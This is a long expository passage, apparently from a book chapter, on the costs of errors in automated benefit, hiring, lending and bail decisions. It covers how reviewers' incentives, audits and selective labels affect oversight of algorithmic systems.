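The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) processed unemployment insurance claims and checked them for fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Bridge Michigan reports that the system's design included no human oversight.

A state review of some of these cases found that the system had been wrong in 93% of them. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found a similar error rate among appeals, only 8% of which upheld the fraud finding. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the auditor's figure may overstate the error rate among all accusations.

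*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports a lower rate from a later review, in which the Michigan agency overturned 6,872 of 14,454 fraud findings, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged income. It reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to obtain. A reversal therefore meant that the agency could not support its accusation, not necessarily that the claimant had reported everything correctly.

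If 7% of a group have committed fraud, accusing all of them minimises expected cost only if missing a fraud is at least 13 times as harmful as making a false accusation. If 52.5% have committed fraud, missing one needs to be only about 0.9 times as harmful. Michigan's officials may not have known how often the system was wrong, but using it had the same effect as choosing those ratios of harm.

Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people who had made valid claims, and that many had to pay restitution. According to Open Minds, the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice, which prevented them from appealing in time. The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left them to trained staff. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that by August 2017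 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

The same agency later made the opposite kind of error on a much larger scale. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it paid out $39 billion in benefits. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan doled out $3.9 billion improper unemployment payments, audit says*, a state audit found that at least $3.9 billion of the agency's payments were improper and that the state would probably never recover most of that money. Misses also harm people outside the agency, since someone has to fund the improper payments.

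### Asking the people affected

An office can ask claimants how they value different outcomes. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports survey answers from people in the United States and Britain about AI that decided benefit claims faster than public servants but wrongly refused more people. The questions compare wrongful refusals with waiting time, so the answers don't show how many wrongful refusals people would accept to stop one bad claim.

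In the first survey, 987 Americans rated 36 combinations of speed and error. On average, they treated a one-week shorter wait as worth a 2.4-point increase in the percentage of claims wrongly refused. For 100 claimants, that is 100 fewer weeks of waiting in exchange for 2.4 more wrongful refusals, so one wrongful refusal is equivalent to about 42 weeks of waiting. In a survey of 1,462 people in Britain, the increase was 5 points, which makes one wrongful refusal equivalent to 20 weeks. At the earlier delay cost of 5 per working day, a wrongful refusal would cost about 1,040 based on the American survey and 500 based on the British one. Both are above the office's 400 but well below 4,000, and they would rise if a day's wait cost claimants more than 5.

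These averages hide a difference between claimants and everyone else. On a scale from 0 (a public servant) to 100 (the AI), claimants' answers averaged 5.9 points lower than non-claimants' in the first survey and 5.7 points lower in the second. A third study asked 800 Americans to choose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants and non-claimants gave similar weight to wrongful refusals, but claimants gave about half as much weight to speed. Claimants therefore needed nearly twice as large a gain in speed to accept the same increase in wrongful refusals.

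Non-claimants also misjudged what claimants wanted. In the British survey they overestimated claimants' willingness to use the AI by 4.2 points, even though they could earn money for accurate guesses. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. These gaps are small on a 100-point scale, and *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, dates the first two surveys to 2022. But the overestimate would make an office too willing to automate if it relied on the general public to speak for claimants.

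Some objections to automation are not about cost. British respondents still slightly preferred public servants to AI when the AI was equally fast and made no more errors.

### Choosing whose prices to use

The argument for using the institution's prices is that the institution has to answer for its budget. A legislature decides how much money the office gets, and auditors can check most of its costs. If the office chose its own value for claimants' suffering, it would be making policy that voters had not approved. But an institution can reduce its own costs by passing them to others, as the Australian department did with the search for pay records. It also pays for many errors only when people challenge them. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), which approved the first Robodebt settlement, the Federal Court noted that many benefit recipients were ill-equipped to challenge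 errors.

The case for using claimants' prices instead is strong. Claimants suffer the loss, can't take their claim to a competing office and, as Dong and colleagues found, have preferences that other people misjudge. But if the cost table contained only the claimant's own losses, the office would never refuse anyone, because a claimant loses nothing directly when the office pays someone else's bad claim and the price of a miss would therefore be zero. The repriced example avoids this by combining the claimant's price for a wrongful refusal with the office's price for a miss.

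Adding up everyone's losses removes the incentive to shift losses, because moving a loss from one person to another leaves the total unchanged. In the claims example, a wrongful refusal would cost 4,400 and the threshold would be about 81%. However, it is difficult to decide what to include. If 1,000 of the claimant's loss is the unpaid benefit, the office keeps that money, so the loss to society is 3,400. By the same reasoning, paying a bad claim transfers money to the recipient, which costs society nothing unless the total leaves out the recipient's gain or includes other effects, such as encouraging more bad claims. Small savings for many taxpayers can also outweigh severe harm to a few claimants in the total.

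Legal limits can protect those few whatever the total. In the 2021 judgment, the Federal Court called it "fundamental" that a debt should have a proper legal basis before the state asserts it. An office can apply such a rule by excluding unlawful arrangements and choosing the one with the lowest expected cost from the rest. How well this protects people depends on what the law requires. A rule that a person must review every refusal would still allow the office to use anchored caseworkers, who uphold most of the machine's wrongful refusals. Someone also has to enforce the limit. Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that income averaging might not be consistent with the law, but Robodebt began the following year.

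## How incentives change the reviewer's effort

Even when a law requires a caseworker to review every refusal, it is hard to ensure that the caseworker reads the file. The models so far use fixed error rates for each reviewer. But if careful reading is tiring and nobody notices when a reviewer skips it, accuracy depends partly on how much effort the reviewer chooses to make.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a rule for this choice. Let *P*ₘ be the probability that the machine is right and *P*ₕ the probability that the reviewer is right after working through the case. Let *k* be what the effort costs the reviewer, and *s* the reviewer's stake, meaning the reward for being right plus the penalty for being wrong. Doing the work gains the reviewer (*P*ₕ − *P*ₘ)*s* on average, so a rational reviewer accepts the machine's answer unexamined when

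*P*ₘ ≥ *P*ₕ − *k*/*s*.

Suppose a reviewer who does the work is right 95% of the time, and the effort costs 15% of the stake. This reviewer will accept the answers of any machine that is right at least 80% of the time. With a machine that is right 75% of the time, the reviewer does the work and 95% of decisions are correct. If the office buys a machine that is right 85% of the time, the reviewer stops working and accuracy falls to 85%. If the stake were four times as large and the effort cost the same, the cut-off would rise from 80% to about 91%, and the reviewer would keep working with either machine.

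### Giving the person the final say

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) ask who should have the final say when that choice affects a person's effort. In their model, a principal and a human agent must choose among several "projects". For example, a company and a hiring manager might choose among candidates for a job.

Suppose the company's favourite candidate is worth 100 to the company and 5 to the manager. The manager's favourite is worth 90 to the company and 10 to the manager. A third candidate would be so bad for both that neither would pick a candidate at random. Leaving the job unfilled is worth 0 to both.

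At first, nobody knows which candidate is which. The company gives the final say to either the manager or the AI, and the manager then decides how hard to investigate. Effort *e* is the probability that the manager finds out which candidate is which, and it costs the manager 6.25*e*². The AI finds out with probability *E*, at no extra cost, and then recommends the company's best candidate. The one without the final say reports any findings, and the other can verify them before choosing.

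If the manager decides, the company's expected payoff is 90*e* + 100*E*(1 − *e*), because the company gets the AI's candidate only when the manager finds nothing. If the AI decides, the expected payoff is 100*E* + 90*e*(1 − *E*).

Suppose *E* is 50%. A manager with the final say gets 10 from a successful investigation and an average of 2.5 from relying on the AI, so success is worth an extra 7.5. If the AI has the final say, the manager's findings matter only when the AI finds nothing, so success is worth 5. Each further unit of effort costs the manager 12.5*e*. The manager therefore chooses an effort of 7.5/12.5, or 60%, with the final say and 5/12.5, or 40%, without it.

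| Chance that the AI finds out | Effort if the manager decides | Effort if the AI decides | Company's payoff if the manager decides | Company's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 72 | 72 |
| 20% | 72% | 64% | 70.4 | 66.1 |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 74 | 68 |
| 90% | 44% | 8% | 90 | 90.7 |

At 50%, the company should leave the final say with the manager. If effort stayed at 60% either way, giving it to the AI would be better, with a payoff of 77. The AI should have the final say only when its chance of finding out is above 87.5%. (The working paper's own condition for this choice has the effort ratio upside down, so these figures come directly from the payoffs.)

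The table also shows why a company might invest less in its AI. Adding an AI that succeeds 20% of the time lowers the company's payoff from 72 to 70.4, even though the AI is free, because the manager relies on it and investigates less. If the manager decides, the AI has to succeed more than 40% of the time for the company to gain from it.

A biased AI can help for a similar reason. Suppose the 50% AI always recommended a candidate worth 80 to the company and only 1 to the manager. Success would then be worth 9.5 to the manager, who would raise effort to 76% to avoid depending on the AI. The company's payoff would rise from 74 to 78. Athey and colleagues call such an AI an *antagonistic AI*. The AI leaves the manager worse off, and their model assumes that the manager never quits.

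Having the final say motivates the manager only because the manager and the company want different candidates. If the manager liked the company's candidate just as much, effort would be the same under either arrangement, and the company would have no reason to withhold authority from the AI. The model leaves out bonuses, which might be a cheaper way to get effort than using a worse AI.

### Evidence that better machines reduce effort

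In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications, deciding whether the applicant's mathematical ability was good enough for an interview. The applications used data from people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

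Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a nearly perfect one, and told those with an AI how accurate their AI was. The results cover the last 32 applications, after 12 practice rounds with feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Nearly perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
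| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters clearly spent longer on each application with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI, but those with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI. The weaker AI seems to have slowed people down, rather than the better AI making them careless. How often they clicked to open parts of an application did not differ significantly.

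The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance. On a ten-point scale that also included recruiters' confidence, the 75% AI had an advantage of borderline significance.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% AI would have done much better without the recruiters. The figures in the table imply that when recruiters rejected its advice, they were right only about three times in ten. The company would have gained more by letting this AI decide than by making the recruiters more alert. Collins also notes that the instructions said the better AI had performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the other had performed "well" with "some", so the wording may explain part of the effect.

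There appears to be no direct replication. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* still cites the experiment as a 2022 working paper.

The closest recent support comes from a fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025). This may do little harm if the AI's confidence is justified. The plan for the experiment's second round, by the same researchers, was to have 2,000 participants (*A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, 2024). *AI assisted teams outperform AI led teams but not human only team* (2026), a study of people checking published research, found no measurable benefit from AI assistance, and teams that used it detected fewer major errors. That study didn't vary the quality of the AI, so it can't show whether a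 better one would have reduced effort further.

Better AI may also change who agrees to review. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academic peer review, where a reviewer can decline, do the work or let an AI do it. Once the AI is good enough, less conscientious people who used to decline start to accept and leave the work to the AI. The journal then has more reviewers but gets less effort from them on average.

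### Blame, quotas and approval without examination

Suppose a caseworker is immune to anchoring and, after reading a refused claim carefully, would make errors independent of the machine's. The caseworker would pay 5 to avoid the effort of reading. The caseworker also bears 1% of the office's loss from each error, perhaps through a worse appraisal, and so loses 10 by releasing a bad claim and 4 by upholding a wrongful refusal.

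Careful reading saves the office about 140 per refused claim, before the cost of the work. The caseworker bears 1% of the office's losses, so reading saves the caseworker only 1.40. This is less than the 5 that the work costs the caseworker, who therefore upholds the refusal without reading the file. Careful reading is worthwhile only for a caseworker who bears at least about 3.6% of the office's losses.

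Blame is often lopsided too. A caseworker who overturns a refusal is personally responsible if the claim turns out to be bad, but one who upholds a wrongful refusal can blame the machine. The office may never learn of the mistake unless the claimant appeals. If one in ten claimants appeals, the caseworker's average cost for upholding a wrongful refusal is only 0.40.

Suppose the caseworker reads the file anyway and concludes that the claim is valid, though there is still about a 10% chance that it is bad. Overturning the refusal has an expected personal cost of 0.97, and upholding it has one of 0.36. The caseworker is better off upholding a refusal that is probably wrong, so reading the file would be pointless even if it took no effort. Overturning is better only if more than about 27% of wrongful refusals come back to the caseworker. If agreeing with the machine carried no penalty, the caseworker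 would have to be certain that a claim was valid before overturning its refusal.

If every caseworker behaves this way, the office pays 15,600 a month for reviews that change nothing.

Quotas can have a similar effect on caseworkers who want to do the job well. Suppose reading a file carefully takes 12 minutes, upholding a refusal without reading the file takes one, and the office demands ten files an hour. Caseworkers then have time to read fewer than half of the files. Compared with reading all 780 refusals, the quota saves 7,800 a month in wages but adds about 59,400 in error costs.

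There is little direct evidence on quotas. *The give-up reflex* describes Padmakumar and colleagues' controlled study of 40 people, in which reliance on AI rose by 43% under time pressure. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment also gave the AI's estimate slightly more weight when they had only ten seconds.

Private incentives can also lead people to override a machine more often. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), a treatment meant to make participants concerned about their image reduced how often they followed an AI by 4.5 percentage points. Participants knew the AI was right 85% of the time, and the answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time. An office that praised staff for independence could therefore get more overrides without getting better decisions.

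### Paying reviewers for the errors they find

Since nearly half of the refusals are wrong, a bonus for each wrongful refusal found would reward caseworkers for overturning everything, so the office also has to charge them for each bad claim released. With a bonus of 12 and a charge of 12, caseworkers do better by reading carefully than by upholding or overturning every refusal unread. The net bonuses would come to about 4,000 a month, and a second reading of the 412 or so overturned refusals would add about 8,200. The total of 12,200 is small compared with the 93,360 that careful review is worth, provided the second reader is careful and gets the answer right.

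Paying reviewers for overall accuracy becomes much more expensive as the machine improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes this problem, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. If the machine is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who accepts every answer without checking still collects 99% of the rewards for correct answers.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on whether final answers are correct, the payment needed to sustain a reviewer's effort rises without limit as the machine's error rate approaches zero. In their simplest case, effort *e* is the chance of catching a machine error, and it costs the reviewer *e*²/2. If the machine errs with probability *p* and the office pays *R* for each correct answer, the reviewer chooses an effort of *Rp*. To have the reviewer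 catch 80% of its errors, the office must pay 8 per correct answer when the machine errs 10% of the time and 80 when it errs 1% of the time, even though the effort costs the reviewer only 0.32. More complicated pay rules can slow this growth, but they can't put a limit on it if they still depend only on correctness.

The proof doesn't cover a bonus paid only for correcting the machine, because such a bonus also depends on what the machine answered. At an error rate of 1%, that bonus would still have to be 80, but the office would pay it on only 0.8% of files, an average of 0.64 per file. The office would need to find out whether each correction was right, and reviewers might put little value on a large bonus they rarely received.

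Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they could accept an AI's answer or classify it themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had classified the photograph themselves. A third group earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had classified the photograph themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

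Both bonuses reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, from 51% to 13% with the flat bonus and 20% with the targeted one. But accuracy changed little, from 64.3% without a bonus to 63.2% with the flat one and 65.3% with the targeted one. Some participants admitted that even when they already agreed with the AI, they chose to solve the photograph themselves just to collect the bonus.

Holstein and colleagues report the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but they are a tenth of a standard deviation or less, too small for an ordinary test with 60 people per group to distinguish from chance. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. They finished an average of 23.6 photographs instead of 25.4, so they probably got fewer right in total. An office with a long queue might lose more from the delay than it gained in accuracy.

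### Auditing reviewers

Random audits can motivate careful reading without a bonus. Suppose the office rereads 5% of the decisions on refused claims, at a cost of 780 a month, and penalises the caseworker for each wrong one. A caseworker who upholds every refusal unread is wrong 49% of the time, compared with 6% for one who reads carefully. Reading therefore lowers the chance of a penalty by about 2 percentage points per file. To outweigh an effort cost of 5, the penalty must be at least 235, nearly twelve times what the office pays for a review.

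Ordinary audits become less effective as machine errors become rarer, because a careless reviewer is seldom caught. Yin and colleagues' proof covers random spot checks for this reason. Their solution is to plant errors, for which the office already knows the right answers, and pay the reviewer a bonus for correcting each one. If 10% of files contain a planted error and the bonus is 8, the reviewer again chooses 80% effort, however rare the machine's own errors are, and the expected bonus is 0.64 per file.

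Yin and colleagues suggest drawing planted errors from the machine's past mistakes, as with the test claims used to measure anchoring, so that reviewers can't recognise them without doing the work. In simulations, their full method, which also chose which cases to send to people, cost about 70% to 80% less than the alternatives for equally precise statistical estimates. The simulated reviewers responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes, and effort never led them to change a correct answer. Real caseworkers can change correct answers, so a benefits office would also have to plant correct refusals. Adding 80 test files to the 780 real ones would cost 1,600 a month before any bonuses.

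### Sharing liability

Liability can fall on the institution as well as the reviewer. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that a principal who fails to oversee an agent that causes harm can be liable for negligent supervision. This gives the office a reason to pay for audits but doesn't directly motivate a caseworker to read the file.

The office could motivate caseworkers by charging them 3.6% of its losses, which is about 36 for each bad claim released and 14 for each wrongful refusal upheld. If only one wrongful refusal in ten were discovered, the charge for each one discovered would have to be about 143. Charging for only one kind of error would push caseworkers towards the other. Even careful caseworkers would pay a total of about 1,500 a month for honest mistakes, and would probably want higher wages. These figures are predictions from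 the model, and real caseworkers might respond by avoiding difficult claims or leaving the job.

### Choosing cases that reward careful reading

An office can also make effort more worthwhile by changing which cases reviewers see. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, the best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and sent uncertain cases to people along with the AI's prediction. Showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. The referral band in the claims example also sends uncertain cases to people. The machine's preferred action would be wrong for about half of the 800 claims in the band, so careful caseworkers would often find errors, and the office could motivate them with modest bonuses or penalties.

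## Missing outcomes and feedback loops

The referral band contains plenty of errors for careful caseworkers to find, but it also determines which claims anyone checks. Each month caseworkers read 800 claims, and the machine settles the other 9,200 alone. The claims example gives the machine's error rate on those 9,200, but a real office would have to measure it.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

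Researchers use the term *selective labels* for outcome data that exist only where the institution made a particular decision. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, and a bank sees repayments only from people it lent to. Waiting can fill the gap in breast screening, where a missed cancer may come to light before the next appointment, but not in lending, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay.

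*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on these outcomes estimates how likely an outcome is only among people whom a human has already selected, even though it appears to estimate this for everyone.

Suppose 100 people with identical incomes and credit records apply for a loan. A loan officer interviews them all and lends to 60, of whom 6 default. A model trained on the bank's records predicts a 10% risk of default for anyone with this profile. If the bank used the model and lent whenever the predicted risk was below 15%, it would lend to all 100.

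The records can't show whether replacing the officer with the model is a good idea. Perhaps the officer judges character well, and 20 of the 40 people refused would have defaulted. Replacing the officer would then raise defaults from 6 to 26. But the interviews may be worthless, in which case perhaps only 4 of the 40 would have defaulted and the officer turned away 36 good borrowers. The 60 approved loans would look the same in either case, and the model and the officer agree on all of them. Because the officer approved all 60, these loans can reveal wrong approvals but not wrong refusals.

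The simplest way to handle missing outcomes is to assume that the people refused would have behaved like accepted people with the same records. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) use this assumption in one of their methods in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. They weight each visible outcome by one divided by the chance of seeing it, so if the bank accepts a quarter of a group, each accepted person in that group counts as four people. In the loan example, the assumption gives the 40 people refused a 10% risk, which is far too low if the officer is skilled at judging risk in interviews. The estimate is right only if the interviews add no useful information.

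The assumption is least believable when the decision-maker knows something missing from the data. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions can hide the outcome. Those decisions depend on the same judgements the model is meant to support, and perhaps on things doctors notice at the bedside. The paper evaluates models against recorded outcomes where these are certain, and otherwise against experts' guesses about what would have happened. The model's score therefore partly measures agreement with doctors.

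### Lenient and strict judges

Differences between decision-makers can reveal some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns cases to two judges at random, so their defendants are alike on average.

| | Defendants | Released | Released and missed court | Detained, outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 1,000 | 600 | 60 | 400 |
| Lenient judge | 1,000 | 800 | 120 | 200 |

Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced a method called *contraction* in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It starts with the 800 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all on record, so nobody has to guess how a detained person would have behaved. An algorithm ranks them by risk and "detains" the riskiest 200, leaving 600 released, as many as the strict judge released. If 45 of those 600 missed court, compared with 60 of the people the strict judge released, the algorithm did better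 at the same release rate.

The 600 were screened twice, however, first by the lenient judge and then by the algorithm. The judge had already detained 200 people, perhaps because of something that happened in the courtroom, and an algorithm working alone might release some of them. Contraction in this example therefore tests an algorithm that follows a lenient judge, and it lacks the outcomes needed to test any policy that would release more than 80% of defendants. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and instead treats the choice of judge as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether a defendant goes free but not how that defendant would behave.

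*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's, using the near-random assignment of judges among other methods. In one simulation, the algorithm's release rule reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

These gains are large, but both simulations release some defendants whom judges had detained, so they depend on estimates of how those defendants would have behaved. The judges may also have cared about outcomes other than the one the algorithm predicts. Kleinberg and colleagues checked two likely ones and found that violent crime also fell and that the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

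Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, objects to how the study pooled all the judges' decisions. Concluding from pooled data that judges predict badly requires assuming that they all weigh jail against misconduct in the same way for every type of defendant, and that their private information doesn't vary from judge to judge. If one judge is more reluctant to jail people than another, that difference in values can look like an error in the pooled comparison.

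### Bounds in place of estimates

With weaker assumptions, the data give a range. In the table, the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants include 120 who missed court and 200 whose behaviour is unknown. If the judge had released everyone, between 120 and 320 would have missed court. The strict judge's defendants are similar to the lenient judge's on average, so the same range applies to them. The strict judge released 60 defendants who missed court, so between 60 and 260 of the 400 detained would have missed it too, or 15% to 65%. Without the lenient judge's data, the range would be 0% to 100%.

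Rambachan uses bounds of this kind to test judges one at a time. Suppose a judge released a group of defendants with similar records, 70% of whom missed court, and detained another group, of whom at most 65% would have missed court if released. The judge has ranked the two groups wrongly, whatever private information the judge had. The test must also assume which characteristics a judge might care about for their own sake. The main example assumes that a judge might treat defendants differently because of race, but that a record of missed court dates matters only as a sign of risk. If every characteristic could matter for its own sake, or if the missing outcomes could take any value, no pattern of decisions would prove a mistake.

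On New York City data from 2008 to 2013, at least 20% of judges failed the test. Their decisions responded too little to the difference between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants. Rambachan calculated how automation would change a weighted total of jailing and missed court dates, in the worst case that the missing outcomes allowed. Automating only the decisions where judges made these mistakes never worsened that total and improved it by up to 20%. Replacing the judges entirely made it up to 25% worse under some weights. The mistakes were at the extremes of predicted risk, so this result supports a similar division to the referral band, with the machine deciding the clearest cases.

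Contraction and bounds both depend on someone having made the other decision in similar cases. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024), which compares a proposed algorithm with existing decisions, assumes that every kind of case had some chance of receiving either decision. If every judge detains everyone with a certain record, comparing judges can't show what those people would have done if released. Liu and colleagues show that some conclusions hold without any assumption about how the missing outcomes arose. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they can sometimes prove that an existing algorithm can be improved, and construct one that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

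### What a random audit buys

A benefits office has an easier remedy than a court, because a caseworker can usually read the file on a paid claim and find out whether it was valid. Without a referral band, the claims machine pays 9,220 claims a month, of which 100 are invalid. Auditing 300 of the paid claims at random costs 6,000 and finds about three invalid ones.

The audit also produces false findings. Caseworkers wrongly judge 2% of valid claims to be bad, which is about six of the 297 valid claims in the sample. The audit therefore reports about nine bad claims, and an office that accepted this count without checking it would conclude that the machine was paying about 270 bad claims a month. A second, more careful reading of those nine is essential and costs only 180.

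Suppose it confirms that three are bad. The 95% confidence interval for the share of payments that are bad is then 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 20 to 270 claims. The machine refuses 400 bad claims, so it could be catching anywhere from 60% to 95% of all bad claims, a range far too wide for calculating the office's total cost.

Yet it is just enough to settle whether caseworkers should read every payment. Doing so is worthwhile only if more than about 3.1% of payments are bad, and the whole range is below that. If the audit had confirmed four bad claims, the range would have reached 3.4%, which is too high to settle the decision. A year of audits would cost 72,000, find about 39 bad claims and narrow the range to between 70 and 140 a month, as long as nothing changed during the year.

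Three bad claims are too few to show what kind of claim the machine gets wrong. The office would learn more by auditing a larger share of the doubtful claims than of the safe ones. In the earlier example with four score groups, the paid claims include 220 doubtful ones, each with a 25% chance of being bad, and 9,000 safe ones, each with a 0.5% chance. If the office audited 100 doubtful claims and 200 safe ones, it would find about 25 bad claims in the first group and one in the second. Each audited claim represents 2.2 claims in the first group and 45 in the second, so the estimated total is 55 + 45 = 100 bad claims. The estimate for the safe group is still imprecise, because one more bad claim in that sample would add 45 to the total.

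The office bears most of the burden of these audits as long as it pays the claims first and checks them afterwards. Claimants may still have to find documents, but random selection spreads that work evenly.

A bank can learn whether refused applicants would have repaid only by lending to some of them. In the loan example, lending to 10 of the 40 people refused would probably settle whether the officer was skilled. Three or more defaults would point to a skilled officer, and the chance of a wrong conclusion would be below 5% whether or not the officer was skilled. But if the officer is skilled, about five of the ten would default. The bank would lose money on those loans, and the borrowers would have debts they couldn't pay.

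In bail, much of the harm from experimenting falls on people outside the institution. A court that released detained defendants at random would expose possible victims to a risk they hadn't agreed to. Detaining people at random would harm them, and the court would learn nothing because it can't observe what they would have done if released. An institution can limit the harm by experimenting only on cases close to its threshold, where the two decisions have nearly the same expected cost, but it then learns little about the cases it considers clear.

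### Training the next model on the gap

Deferral also leaves a gap in the data an office uses to retrain its machine. Caseworkers label only the 800 claims in the referral band, of which 287 (36%) are bad, compared with 5% of all claims. The 9,000 claims the machine pays alone have no labels. If the office records all of them as valid, it trains the next machine on 45 bad claims a month labelled as good.

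The gap matters most when claims change. Suppose a new kind of false claim gets a very low score and grows until it makes up 400 of the 9,000 automatic payments. The office loses 400,000 a month, but caseworkers never see one of these claims, and each month adds 400 more of them, labelled "valid", to the records used to train the next machine. A random audit of 300 automatic payments is too small to estimate a low error rate well, but it would give good warning of a change this large, because it would turn up about 15 bad claims instead of the usual one or two.

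Having people read more of the deferred cases doesn't make up for leaving the automated ones unchecked. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) tested this on a method for totaling the sums of money in administrative texts, where AI readers settled some texts and people read a sample of the rest. When the method accepted 98% of the material without a person reading it, intervals designed to contain the true total 95% of the time did so at most 8% of the time. When people read 75 texts or more, the intervals never contained it. The extra reading reduced uncertainty about the sampled part but didn't correct the machine's errors in the accepted part, so the intervals narrowed around the wrong total.

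Acting on such data can also widen the gap. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed software that sends police where past records show most crime. In their model, an urn holds balls of two colours, one colour for each district. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the matching district. If they find a crime, they add a ball of the same colour, which makes another visit more likely.

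If both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start. If one has a rate of 10% and the other 11%, the share of patrols going to the district with the higher rate eventually approaches 100%, but this can take a very long time. By a rough calculation from the model, the record would have to grow about 17 billion-fold for patrols to go from an even split to 90 to 10.

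The loop runs much faster when old records are removed. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland using estimated rates of drug use, and removed 1% of the balls from their urn model after each round. The district with more drug use should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share moved towards 100%. Adding crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where the police go, reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

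Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding findings in proportion to each district's share of patrols. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the system ignores 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other. In simulations, this brought both the urn and PredPol, a commercial system, close to the right split, though PredPol's predictions remained noisy. The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail otherwise. It also needs some patrols in both districts. A benefits office that never reads low-scoring claims has no findings from them to reweight, so it would first have to audit some at random.

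### Deferral methods for incomplete outcomes

Standard deferral training needs the correct answer for every training case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated what happens when some answers are missing, using the rule of a child-welfare hotline, where outcomes exist only for reports that staff decide to investigate. All the models that learned from outcomes became less accurate, with an especially large drop for the deferral method of Madras and colleagues. The paper's own method combines observed outcomes with experts' decisions, using the cases on which experts consistently agree. It did best except in the situation where its authors expected it to fail. However, experts can consistently agree and still be wrong, and the method would then teach the model their shared mistake.

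Methods from 2026 learn while the system runs. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) assumes that after each case the system receives feedback only on the option it chose, either the model or one of several experts. The problem therefore includes a bandit problem, named after a gambler who learns about a slot machine only by playing it. In the hardest settings, the total extra loss from having to learn grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of cases. At that rate, four times as many cases would about double the total extra loss and halve the average per case.

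*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) uses similar feedback but lets the system correct an expert's answer before acting on it. An error in the learned correction then spoils the current answer and also distorts the choice of which expert to ask next. The method estimates how large that distortion could be and accounts for it when choosing an expert.

A benefits office gets even less feedback than this, since it learns nothing after an automatic payment. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a setting closer to the office's. The correct answer arrives only for cases the system defers, and only after the case has waited in the expert's queue. Deferring a case therefore has value beyond preventing a possible error, because it is the only way to learn, but it also delays other cases and their correct answers.

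DeSalvo and colleagues, who train a model by asking at most one expert about each case, argue that bandit methods don't suit their problem. A bandit method requires a single reward for each choice, and they see no clear way to combine the cost of asking an expert now and the later benefit of a better-trained model into one number. An office has to make the same trade-off when it sets an audit budget.

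### Loss of practice

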